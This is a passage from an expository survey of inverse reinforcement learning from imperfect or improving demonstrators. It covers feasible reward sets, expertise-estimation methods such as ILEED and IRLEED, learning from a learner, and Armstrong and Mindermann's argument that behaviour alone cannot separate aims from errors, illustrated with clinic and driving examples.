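In the clinic example, the limits also allow a completely reversed objective. If the wrong treatment for each complaint were actually better by 0.2, each specialist would still be right about half the patients and fall short by 0.1 on average. The limits therefore restrict how much the specialists get wrong, but not which half of the patients they are wrong about.

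Kim and colleagues suggest comparing the demonstrators with a baseline, a policy the developer believes is much worse. The learner picks the feasible reward function under which the demonstrators' average return exceeds the baseline's by the most. If the baseline is a student who treats both complaints wrongly, this rule selects the true gap of 0.2 for both. If no natural baseline exists, Kim and colleagues suggest one that acts at random, but this would fail in the clinic because the two specialists together choose each treatment half the time, so their average is identical to random choice.

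Another remedy is to use a known minimum gap in performance between two demonstrators. If the developer knows that the cardiologist's results are better than the student's by at least 0.05 per patient, the right treatment for chest pain must be better than the wrong one by at least 0.1, which rules out both the flat and the reversed function. Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, also compare demonstrators, but they use only the order, not the size of the gap.

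Without such information, a cautious system can choose the action or policy whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that most methods instead pick an arbitrary member of the set and act as if it were the true objective. In the clinic, the smallest worst-case loss is 0.1 per patient, and the system can achieve it by copying either specialist. So the limits alone don't justify doing anything more ambitious than imitation.

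### Tests against maximum-entropy IRL

Kim and colleagues compared their method with maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It looks for behaviour that matches the demonstrators' on average and is otherwise as random as possible. This amounts to fitting the Boltzmann-rational model with the long-run value of each action, Q(s, a), in place of its immediate reward:

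P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

When maximum-entropy IRL treats all demonstrations as coming from one person, the policy it learns matches their average quality. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that the policy's return equals the demonstrators' average return if each supplies the same number of demonstrations.

One of Kim and colleagues' proofs shows how a maximum-entropy fit can favor the wrong action. Suppose one demonstrator takes the right action 99% of the time and two others always take the wrong one. If all three have a β of 1, the fit gives the right action a probability of 33% and rates the wrong action as better. If the bad demonstrators have a lower β, it takes more of them to outvote the good one, but enough of them still will. With feasible sets, the good demonstrator's limit of 0.01 ensures that the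 wrong action can be better by no more than about 0.01, while the bad demonstrators' limit of 1 excludes nothing. This works only because the learner was told which demonstrator was good.

Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, and the task was to reach one corner. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single shortcut, so none was close to optimal. The table shows how far truly optimal behaviour falls short under the learned reward function, averaged over 20 random maps.

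| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more shortcut each time | Feasible sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more shortcut each time | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A different single shortcut each | Feasible sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A different single shortcut each | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because the feasible-set method combined 20 small pieces of knowledge, while maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved. A flat reward function would get zero, the best possible score on this measure, but the feasible-set method avoids choosing a flat function by maximising the demonstrators' advantage over a baseline.

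However, every demonstrator had a limit of 0.1 and a β of 1, even when one knew a single shortcut and another knew all 20. Neither method received information about who was more skilled. The experiment is good evidence for combining limits instead of pooling behaviour, but it doesn't show that knowing differences in skill helps. It also didn't test methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill.

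The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on arithmetic questions that take one to five steps. Each step calls one of five tools, such as "add" or "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool.

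The feasible-set method did so 70.2% of the time on average, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum-entropy IRL did so 32.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the baseline answers in this test were correct answers with every tool replaced by "unknown", the same error that the demonstrators made. Subtracting the baseline from the demonstrations therefore cancels the errors and leaves only the correct steps. Maximum-entropy IRL did not have this advantage. Real people's mistakes are rarely this uniform.

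### Estimating skill from the demonstrations

The main alternative is to estimate each demonstrator's skill along with the objective. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) did this for one person at a time in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*. In their simulations, a person steered a robot across a map with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The robot used Bayesian inference to estimate the person's skill and how much they cared about each of these rules. It could infer only the product of skill and reward from the person's choices, so the researchers fixed the scale by making the rules' weights add up to 1.

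Robots that assumed the wrong skill level estimated the person's preferences less accurately than robots that estimated skill and preferences together, particularly when the person was not an expert. The comparison favoured joint estimation, though, because the fixed assumption was always wrong and the joint estimator's candidates always included the true answer.

ILEED, which Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) presented in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, handles many demonstrators whose skill varies by situation. It describes each state by the skills it calls for and each demonstrator by the skills they have. The better the match, the closer the demonstrator's expertise ρ is to 1. The chance that demonstrator i takes action a is then

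P(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions)

where π* is the optimal policy. REALM later used the same mixture of skill and random guessing for raters' labels, but with a single reliability for each rater. ILEED searches for the policy and skills that make the recorded actions most likely.

Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED, a method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, on recordings of six people of varying ability steering a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven mixtures of operators, compared with 61.6% for the strongest method that ignored who had supplied each recording. With all six operators, both methods succeeded 78% of the time. On chess endgames from players in five rating groups, ILEED ranked the groups' expertise correctly, though its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

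Letting skill vary by situation helped in only one test, which Beliaev and colleagues designed for the purpose. Three simulated demonstrators were each expert at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. When the demonstrators acted correctly half the time in the tasks they weren't expert at, ILEED scored 0.86 and the best demonstrator scored 0.90.

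ILEED can confuse a random policy with a poor attempt at a better one. Suppose everyone takes the first of two actions 70% of the time. The optimal policy could do the same, with everyone following it perfectly, or it could always take the first action, with everyone having an expertise of 0.4, since 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the data are enough to distinguish these cases if the skills each state requires are already known and the states overlap in the right way. ILEED also learns only a policy, not a reward function, so it can't be used to measure how much a mistake matters.

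Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, estimates a reward function r shared by all demonstrators. It gives each demonstrator i a rationality parameter βᵢ and a personal bias εᵢ, and assumes that they act as if the reward were r + εᵢ. In each round, it adjusts r to match everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to demonstrators with a high βᵢ, and adjusts each εᵢ to explain the behaviour that r does not.

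In simulated grid-worlds with 121 combinations of bias and randomness, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those of maximum-entropy IRL. In a test on Atari games, the researchers added recordings of skilled human players, which had different colours and frame rates, to recordings of a trained program. On Space Invaders, the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while the score of a standard method stayed at about 755. On Q*bert, IRLEED's score rose from 8,049 to 9,336 and the standard method's from 8,092 to 8,182.

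Beliaev and Pedarsani admit that they can't guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward. It could fit the data with a shared reward of zero and attribute everything each person does to bias. To discourage this, it penalises large biases. The penalty makes sense if biases differ from person to person, as they did in the grid-world experiments, where the researchers drew each demonstrator's bias independently from a distribution centred on zero. If everyone had the same bias, the penalty would favour treating that bias as part of the shared reward.

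The most recent of these methods drops the assumption that mistakes are random. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's record as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal steps, in unknown proportions. The method trains a classifier to predict who took each step. If 90% of one person's steps are optimal and 10% of another's are, a step typical of the first person is probably optimal. The method alternates between scoring the steps and re-estimating the proportions, much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does for raters.

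Pan and colleagues' method beat earlier methods in simulated control tasks, even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's steps were optimal. But it assumes that everyone makes the same kinds of mistakes. Swapping the labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" would also fit the data equally well, so the method needs at least one answer from an expert to determine which is which.

### Where the limits come from

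Feasible sets avoid these modelling assumptions by taking each demonstrator's skill as given. Sometimes a developer has good grounds for setting that skill level. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person to give new demonstrations while paying attention to particular features of a task. The learner assigns a high β to those features and a low β to the rest, based on what the robot asked for.

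A limit on total shortfall is harder to justify. A racing team can say that a junior driver is at most two seconds a lap slower than a professional, but only because it already knows that lap time matters. To say that a junior doctor's advice is at most 0.1 worse than the best possible advice, somebody needs a scale for measuring patients' welfare, which is much of what the learner is supposed to find out.

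Qualifications are a poor guide to a demonstrator's skill. A developer might reasonably assume that doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds are close to optimal because they have medical degrees. Before any learning took place, that assumption would rule out every reward function under which needless antibiotics do serious harm.

Setting a demonstrator's limit too low can make the learner rule out the true objective. In the clinic example, suppose the developer overrates the dermatologist and sets her limit at 0.02 instead of 0.1. Since she treats all chest pain wrongly, the learner infers that the right treatment for chest pain is better by at most 0.04, which excludes the true gap of 0.2. With the student as baseline, the learner selects gaps of 0.04 for chest pain and 0.2 for rashes, so it will treat a mistake about a rash as five times as serious as one about chest pain.

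Setting generous limits is safer but doesn't solve the problem. If the dermatologist's limit were 0.3, the learner would select a gap of 0.6 for chest pain, three times the true figure, because each selected gap in this example is twice the limit the developer set. The second recovery theorem has a similar weakness, because it needs limits that don't exclude the truth and are also close to the demonstrators' shortfalls.

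The learner cannot detect an overly tight limit from the limits alone, because a flat reward function satisfies all of them and the feasible set is therefore never empty. A minimum performance gap can expose the error. If the cardiologist is known to beat the student by at least 0.05 per patient, the gap for chest pain must be at least 0.1, which contradicts the dermatologist's limit of 0.02. No reward function then satisfies every condition, so the developer knows that at least one figure is wrong.

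When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while watching for violations and checking performance on held-out tasks. A developer who does this needs a way to judge performance that doesn't depend on the learned reward.

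## What a person's improvement over time reveals about their aims

When a demonstrator gets better at a task, their early and late attempts are like the work of two demonstrators with different levels of skill. A system watching them doesn't need to be told how good they are. It only has to assume that the later attempts are better. The direction of change then shows what the demonstrator is aiming for, even if they never become good at the task. Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether inverse reinforcement learning could be done by watching someone while they learn instead of afterwards, according to *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021). Most methods since then have assumed, in the words of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), that the person already "knows the value of actions".

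### Inferring the reward from one improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice learns a Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob watches, but he doesn't know the rules or speak Japanese. Jacq and colleagues ask whether Bob can work out the game's aim from how Alice's play changes, and then beat both players.

They assume that the trainee makes a "soft policy improvement". She estimates what each action would be worth if she took it now and then carried on behaving as before, and she shifts towards the actions with higher values. If π₁ is her earlier policy and π₂ her later one, then

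π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

Q₁(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and following π₁ afterwards. It includes a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The number α sets the size of that bonus and how random her choices are, so 1/α plays the role of β. Taking logarithms gives

α ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − c(s)

where c(s) is the same for every action in a state. Her later choices therefore reveal her earlier action values, up to one constant per state. To get from values to rewards, the observer removes the part of each value that comes from future steps:

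r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a | s) + αγ · E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) in the next state]

The KL term measures how much her choices in the next state have changed. Jacq and colleagues prove that this reward matches the true one, except for harmless bonuses for entering and leaving states, which IRL can't rule out.

For example, suppose a junior doctor can treat a patient at once, which is worth 0, or first order a test at a cost of 1. After the test, she chooses between a right treatment worth 2 and a wrong one worth 0, and at first she guesses. With α and γ both equal to 1, one soft improvement makes her choose the right treatment 88% of the time and order the test 67% of the time. An observer who knows that the wrong treatment is worth 0 but thinks she is already an expert would infer that the test costs 1.43, because an expert would benefit more from the test and would order it this rarely only if it cost more.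 An observer who knows that she was still guessing when she reconsidered the test would infer the correct cost of 1.

The earlier policy matters only because the task has two steps. If each decision were independent, the KL term would vanish and the formula would be the Boltzmann-rational model applied to her later choices.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid-world, with both policies known exactly. One improvement raised the simulated trainee's score from −19.7 to 0.72, and the reward recovered from that improvement led to the best possible score, 5.68. In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 actions per improvement, assumed the wrong α, and watched trainees that learned in different ways.

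| How the trainee learned | Improvements observed | Trainee's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random mixtures of random and optimal behaviour | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method also worked in three of four simulated robot tasks. In the fourth, a one-legged hopping robot, the observer ended up worse than the trainee had been at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect the trainee fell so often that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal. In all four tasks, they started the reward estimate by imitating the trainee's last recorded behaviour, so the three successes didn't depend on the trainee's improvement alone.

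### Trainees who make small adjustments

People have setbacks as they learn, so their behaviour may get worse for a while. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, therefore drop the requirement of steady improvement. They assume that the trainee adjusts her behaviour in whichever direction would raise her total reward fastest, even if she sometimes overshoots. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each change in behaviour should then equal

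step size × (effect of each adjustment on each feature) × (weights of the features)

The observer looks for the weights that best explain all the changes, using least squares.

One of their examples is a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid. Suppose that braking one unit earlier lowers her speed by 1 and raises her safety by 2, while cutting corners one unit more tightly raises speed by 2 and lowers safety by 1. She starts braking 3 units earlier and leaves her cornering alone. With a step size of 1, her weights for speed (w₁) and safety (w₂) must satisfy

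−w₁ + 2w₂ = 3 and 2w₁ − w₂ = 0

so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. She cares twice as much about safety as about speed, and the calculation never asks how well she drives. A different step size would change both weights by the same factor.

In a grid-world with four kinds of simulated trainee, this method recovered the weights for all four. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the trainee that followed gradients and needed more steps for two of the others. Ramponi and colleagues also succeeded with the hopping robot. But they gave their method two relevant features for that task, the distance moved and the size of the action, while the other method had to fit a neural network.

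Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer rewards without the list of features, using only the trainee's states and actions. When a trainee's policy changes after every attempt, there is only one attempt from which to estimate each policy. They therefore group 15 consecutive attempts, fit one policy to each group, and train a neural network to find rewards that explain the changes between groups. Larger groups provide more data on each policy but make the changes harder to detect.

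In a seven-by-seven grid, a new agent trained on the recovered reward averaged 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 of 5,000 attempts were enough to show the reward's rough shape. But the observer knew the trainee's learning rule and step size. When it fitted policies with a network twice as wide as the trainee's, the score fell to 46.9.

### What an observer can learn without knowing the method

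Observers rarely know a person's learning rule. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. Their example is a system that recommends films to a viewer who is still finding out what she likes.

They consider two kinds of trainee. The first is a "no-regret" learner. Regret is the total reward that the best single action would have earned, minus what the trainee actually earned. The only requirement on her method is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that her average regret per round shrinks to zero. The second chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of the rewards. Her estimate converges on the true rewards, but β stays fixed, so she still sometimes chooses worse films even after she knows what they are worth.

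Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways and add it up over all rounds. The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

| Measure of error | No-regret trainee | Boltzmann trainee |
|---|---|---|
| True reward lost by taking the action the observer ranks first | Success proved | Conjecture |
| Difference between the Boltzmann choice probabilities under the inferred and true rewards | Impossible in general | Conjecture |
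| Largest error in any action's reward | Impossible in general | Success proved, with conditions |

The results are the same for a single repeated decision and for tasks with many states. An observer of a no-regret trainee can find a good action by copying the trainee's last one. If the same decision is repeated and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the trainee's regret.

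A viewer who picks thrillers every evening has no regret whether she enjoys only thrillers or enjoys all films equally. Because she may never try anything else, an observer cannot work out the sizes of her rewards, and learns no more from her than from a demonstrator who is optimal from the start.

A Boltzmann viewer does reveal how much more she values one kind of film than another through how often she picks each, if the observer knows β and waits until she has tried every option. The rewards of rarely chosen options are hard to estimate accurately, though. With a β of 1, if an option's true share is 1% and the observer estimates 1.5%, the estimated reward is off by 0.41. The same error of half a percentage point on a share of 50% shifts the reward by only 0.01.

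The conjectures are less open than they look in the table, because the proved result already limits the loss from choosing the action the observer ranks first. If every inferred reward is within 0.1 of the true reward, that action can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a stronger bound that would hold from the first round and wouldn't get worse when the trainee rarely takes some action.

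The positive result for Boltzmann trainees does not depend on their improvement. The observer counts choices and ignores their order, and the trainee's early ignorance adds error that fades. The observer infers the sizes of the differences in value from mistakes that never stop, as it would with raters who err more often on close calls.

### When the timing of a change is informative

An observer who knows how a trainee decides to drop an option can use the order of the trainee's choices to estimate how much worse that option is than the best one. Guo and colleagues study trainees who repeatedly choose among options with uncertain rewards. In one standard method, the trainee tries all the options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls clearly below the best. The required margin shrinks as the number of tries grows, so an option that is kept longer must be closer to the best.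 With 10,000 rounds in total and rewards between 0 and 1, an option dropped after 200 tries is estimated to be 0.61 below the best, and one dropped after 800 tries 0.30 below.

A trainee who samples every option for a fixed period and then commits to the best also has low regret, but she reveals only which option she chose. Guo and colleagues also prove that an observer generally can't estimate an option's reward accurately if the trainee has hardly tried it, so quick learners are the least informative.

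The observer's estimate may also be wrong because a trainee acts on her beliefs, which may be false. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) shows how to use a trainee's choice probabilities to calculate how much better she believes one option is than another. The calculation becomes unstable once she settles on one option. In medicine, such beliefs can be far from the truth. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for colds sees nearly every patient recover, as they would have without the drugs, so her experience may make her more confident in a useless treatment.

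### When change is not improvement

All the trainees in these experiments were computer programs. The best evidence on people comes from economists who infer what bidders are willing to pay. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) proposed doing this by assuming that bidders end up with little regret, whatever their method. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the assumption on 120 people who bid for advertising positions in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. The researchers had assigned each person a value per click, so they could check whether people improved.

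On average, people improved. But even in the second half of the session, those with the lowest values per click lost more than 50% of what their best fixed bid would have earned, compared with less than 6% for those with the highest. The low-value bidders kept bidding too much, perhaps because they wanted to win. An observer who assumed they had learned to bid well would tend to overestimate what a click was worth to them.

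In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, Nisan and Noti (2017) got better estimates from a weaker assumption. They assumed only that people are more likely to behave in ways that leave less regret. On the same data, where values ranged from 21 to 45 coins, the typical error fell from 6.3 to 4.2 coins under one auction rule and from 8.0 to 5.1 under another.

Nisan and Noti could measure improvement because they had set the objective themselves. An observer trying to infer the objective can't check whether behaviour has improved. If the racing driver's record were reversed, she would brake 3 units later, and the same equations would give weights of −1 and −2, as if she wanted to be slow and unsafe. Both solutions fit perfectly. Only the assumption that later behaviour is better rules out the second, much as a learner needs to assume that most raters are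 reliable to tell which ones are contrary.

Fatigue can produce this backwards record if a driver brakes later and later as the afternoon goes on. Observing the driver again after a break would help to expose it, since a night's sleep should remove tiredness but not skill.

Habit is harder to detect because it lasts. Suppose a doctor's rate of prescribing antibiotics for colds rises from 73% to 98% only because prescribing them has become routine. With an α of 1, an observer who assumes soft improvement would infer that she considers antibiotics better by 4, although her earlier choices implied that she considered them better by 1.

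Changing tastes violate another assumption, that one fixed reward explains all of a person's recorded choices. A viewer who has grown tired of comedies may watch the same films in the same order as one who is discovering that she always preferred thrillers. An observer who assumes a fixed reward would treat the first viewer's earlier choice of comedies as a mistake, although she enjoyed them.

A trainee who learns to please an examiner improves, but at the wrong thing. Suppose a clinic grades junior doctors on patient satisfaction, and its patients, like most of the Bangalore participants, prefer to get antibiotics for a cold. Doctors who learn from their grades will prescribe more antibiotics. Their regret, measured in grades, will fall, and an observer may correctly infer what they are graded on. More data would make that inference more precise, but it would still be about satisfaction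 and not health. Watching the same doctors when nobody is grading them might reveal the difference, unless by then they have come to believe that antibiotics help with colds.

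## The case that behaviour cannot separate aims from errors

Each approach so far has relied on an assumption that couldn't be tested against the data, for example that most raters are right, or that a person's later behaviour is better than their earlier behaviour. Sceptics think no method can avoid this. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour is compatible with every possible aim, however much of that behaviour a learner sees. To infer what people want, the learner needs some prior belief about how they go wrong.

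### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two objects. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. If π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, then

p(R) = π

The learner observes a policy π and tries to infer the reward function R. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π completely. Even so, for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

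A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every cold may want her patients to recover but be wrong about what helps them. She may instead want to please them and be good at it, or want to save the clinic money and be bad at it. Each aim can be paired with a model of how she plans so that the pair predicts exactly the same prescriptions. Even if we knew that she plans perfectly, we couldn't identify her aim from her prescriptions, because she may have false beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's picture of how the world works as something else that behaviour only partly reveals.

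This ambiguity is worse than the ones IRL researchers already knew about. The arbitrary unit of reward does little harm, and watching an optimal person in many environments can resolve much of the remaining doubt. More environments don't necessarily help when the person may be irrational, because the planner can account for her behaviour in those as well. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour is at least half the largest loss possible.

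*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a probabilistic version of the argument. Suppose two people would leave identical records but prefer different actions. A learner that sees only the record answers the same way in both cases, so its chances of being right about each person add up to at most 1, and for at least one of them it is right no more than half the time. More records of the same kind don't change this. Reliable statements of preference, experiments or justified limits on the possibilities could distinguish the two people, but somebody has to decide which statements are reliable and which limits are justified.

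### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, cannot separate aims from errors. Scientists use the razor to choose among the endless hypotheses that fit their data, but here it does not rule out even a seemingly contrived planner that ignores its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann give three absurd readings of any behaviour, shown here for the doctor.

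| Reading | Planner | Reward function | What a competent system would do with that reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Copy her, antibiotics included |
| Reversed | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Avoid everything she does |
| Flat | Ignores the reward and does what the doctor does | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

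To compare these with a sensible reading, they measure each reading's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a reading fits, running its planner on its reward function reproduces the doctor's behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour can't be much longer than the shortest program for that reading. Each absurd reading needs only the program for the behaviour plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 for this action and 0 for the others". All three are therefore close to the shortest possible readings that fit.

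A sensible interpretation of behaviour also has an opposite that takes almost the same length to describe. If one planner pursues health imperfectly, a second can flip the sign of any reward function it receives and then do the same calculation. Given the reward function for illness, the second planner behaves exactly like the doctor. The two interpretations differ by a pair of minus signs, but a system that adopted the second would try to make patients ill.

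These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible reading can be written as a single character, but the designer would already have to know it. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count running time as well as length, and find that versions of the absurd readings still do well.

They conjecture, without proving it, that a sensible reading is longer than the absurd ones because it would have to specify how strong every bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. A detailed reading of the doctor would therefore contain information about whoever is judging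 her. The argument against relying on simplicity doesn't need this conjecture, though, since a tie in simplicity is enough to leave the learner unable to choose.

Yet people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't get these beliefs from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

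Looking inside the person might help separate aims from errors. In their example, Alice calls a bet in poker with a very strong hand. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both calculations lead to the same action, but they use different information and would look different in a computer program. Reading a human brain this way would require knowing what each part of it represents.

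### Whether several people of different skill escape the result

Armstrong and Mindermann analyse one person, while most of the approaches above compare many. Comparing more people does not narrow down the reward function if the planners are unrestricted. For any reward function, each person has a possible planner that ignores it and produces that person's own behaviour, so any shared aim fits the behaviour of a hundred people as well as it fits the behaviour of one.

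Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't separate aims from errors either. If a hundred doctors share an aim, the shortest program for their behaviour may well state the aim once and list each doctor's errors. But a flat reading can use the same program inside its planners and add a line setting every reward to zero. The learner may correctly find a pattern common to all the doctors but fail to determine whether it is their aim or, say, a habit they picked up from the same textbook.

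A trusted ranking of people by skill adds information because the reward function must then give more skilled people higher total reward. This rules out both the flat and the negated reward function, as does a known performance gap between two demonstrators. The copying reading, in which people are rewarded for doing whatever they were observed to do, is harder to rule out.

Suppose three doctors treat ten equally important conditions, each with one right and one wrong treatment. All three wrongly prescribe antibiotics for colds. Of the other nine conditions, the senior doctor treats all nine correctly, the junior doctor seven, and the student four.

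| Doctor | Conditions treated correctly | Conditions treated as the senior doctor treats them |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 9 | 10 |
| Junior | 7 | 8 |
| Student | 4 | 5 |

The reward function "do what the senior doctor does" ranks the doctors correctly and by the right margins, so knowing exactly how much better each doctor is wouldn't rule it out. But a system that adopted it would prescribe antibiotics for colds, as the senior doctor does.

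To exclude the copying reading, the learner needs a doctor who treats colds correctly. If two more doctors differ only in how they treat colds, and the ranking places the one who withholds antibiotics higher, then withholding them must have the higher reward, which contradicts the copying reading. Differences between people can therefore expose an error that the best of them makes.

But that conclusion depended on the ranking. Whoever put that doctor first needed some reason to think that patients with colds are better off without antibiotics. If the ranking had come from patients like most of the Bangalore participants, it would have put the other doctor first, and the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion. Ranking doctors by how fast their patients recover would be more objective, but it assumes that fast recovery is the aim.

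A ranking is therefore an assumption about what counts as good. It is still much easier to provide than a full reward function, because people can often tell who is better at a job without being able to say why. The assumption that a trainee's later attempts are better than her earlier ones is the same kind of ranking.

### Why surpassing people requires a model of their mistakes

A developer who only wants to imitate people doesn't need to separate their aims from their errors. Christiano, an alignment researcher who later co-wrote an early RLHF paper, explained in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) why outperforming people requires this separation.

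A perfect model of the doctor predicts that she will prescribe antibiotics for a cold, and a system that acts on this prediction will prescribe them too. To do better than her, the system needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard. Predictive accuracy, the usual basis for choosing between models, can't show whether it has divided them correctly.

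The "easy" problem in Christiano's title gives the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought even this version was wide open. He doubted science would settle it, since the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is asking for. He thought a simple model of error was roughly right for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally, but he didn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

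### Learning people's biases from data

If nobody can write down a correct model of human error, perhaps a learner can infer one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network as the planner. They assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from task to task, but it still allows one that consistently minimises the negated reward. So they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that the learner knows what the person wanted on some of the tasks. The second is that the person is close to optimal, so the learner starts with a planner that imitates an optimal agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

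They tested both on 12 simulated demonstrators moving around small maps. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and half also chose their moves with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system could earn by planning with the inferred rewards.

| How the learner models the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward, average |
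|---|---|
| Assumes optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

The last two rows use the same data and differ only in the starting assumption. They also illustrate Christiano's point about accuracy. With the optimal demonstrator, the version that did not start by assuming near-optimal behaviour predicted more moves correctly on maps with rearranged walls (72%, against 64% for the other version), even though the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

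In 2019, learning people's biases was hardly worthwhile, because the neural network used to learn the planner planned only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98% of the maximum reward and the learned planners about 87%. The exact planner had no model of bias, but it also did better than the learned ones on every biased demonstrator without noise. It failed badly on several noisy ones.

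In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) largely removed this drawback by doing without a planner. They trained a network on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the benchmark that Shah and colleagues used, the network scored close to the maximum with every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrations were gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking up the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards still closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

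The method worked better with demonstrators who always aimed at the wrong spot than with very noisy ones, because a network can learn to undo a consistent displacement. A learner can therefore correct for systematic error if it has examples of what people wanted when they made the error. In the robot experiments, a simulator supplied those examples for 1,280 tasks, and new demonstrators had to make the same kinds of errors as the earlier ones.

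In experiments with real people, someone has to specify what the people wanted. *Human irrationality*, by Chan, Critch and Dragan, notes that this can be circular, since experimenters who infer people's rewards from a mistaken theory of their biases could then use those rewards to "confirm" the theory. Assigning people a goal avoids this circularity only if they adopt the goal, and the low-value bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions may not have.

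### What a wrong model of error does

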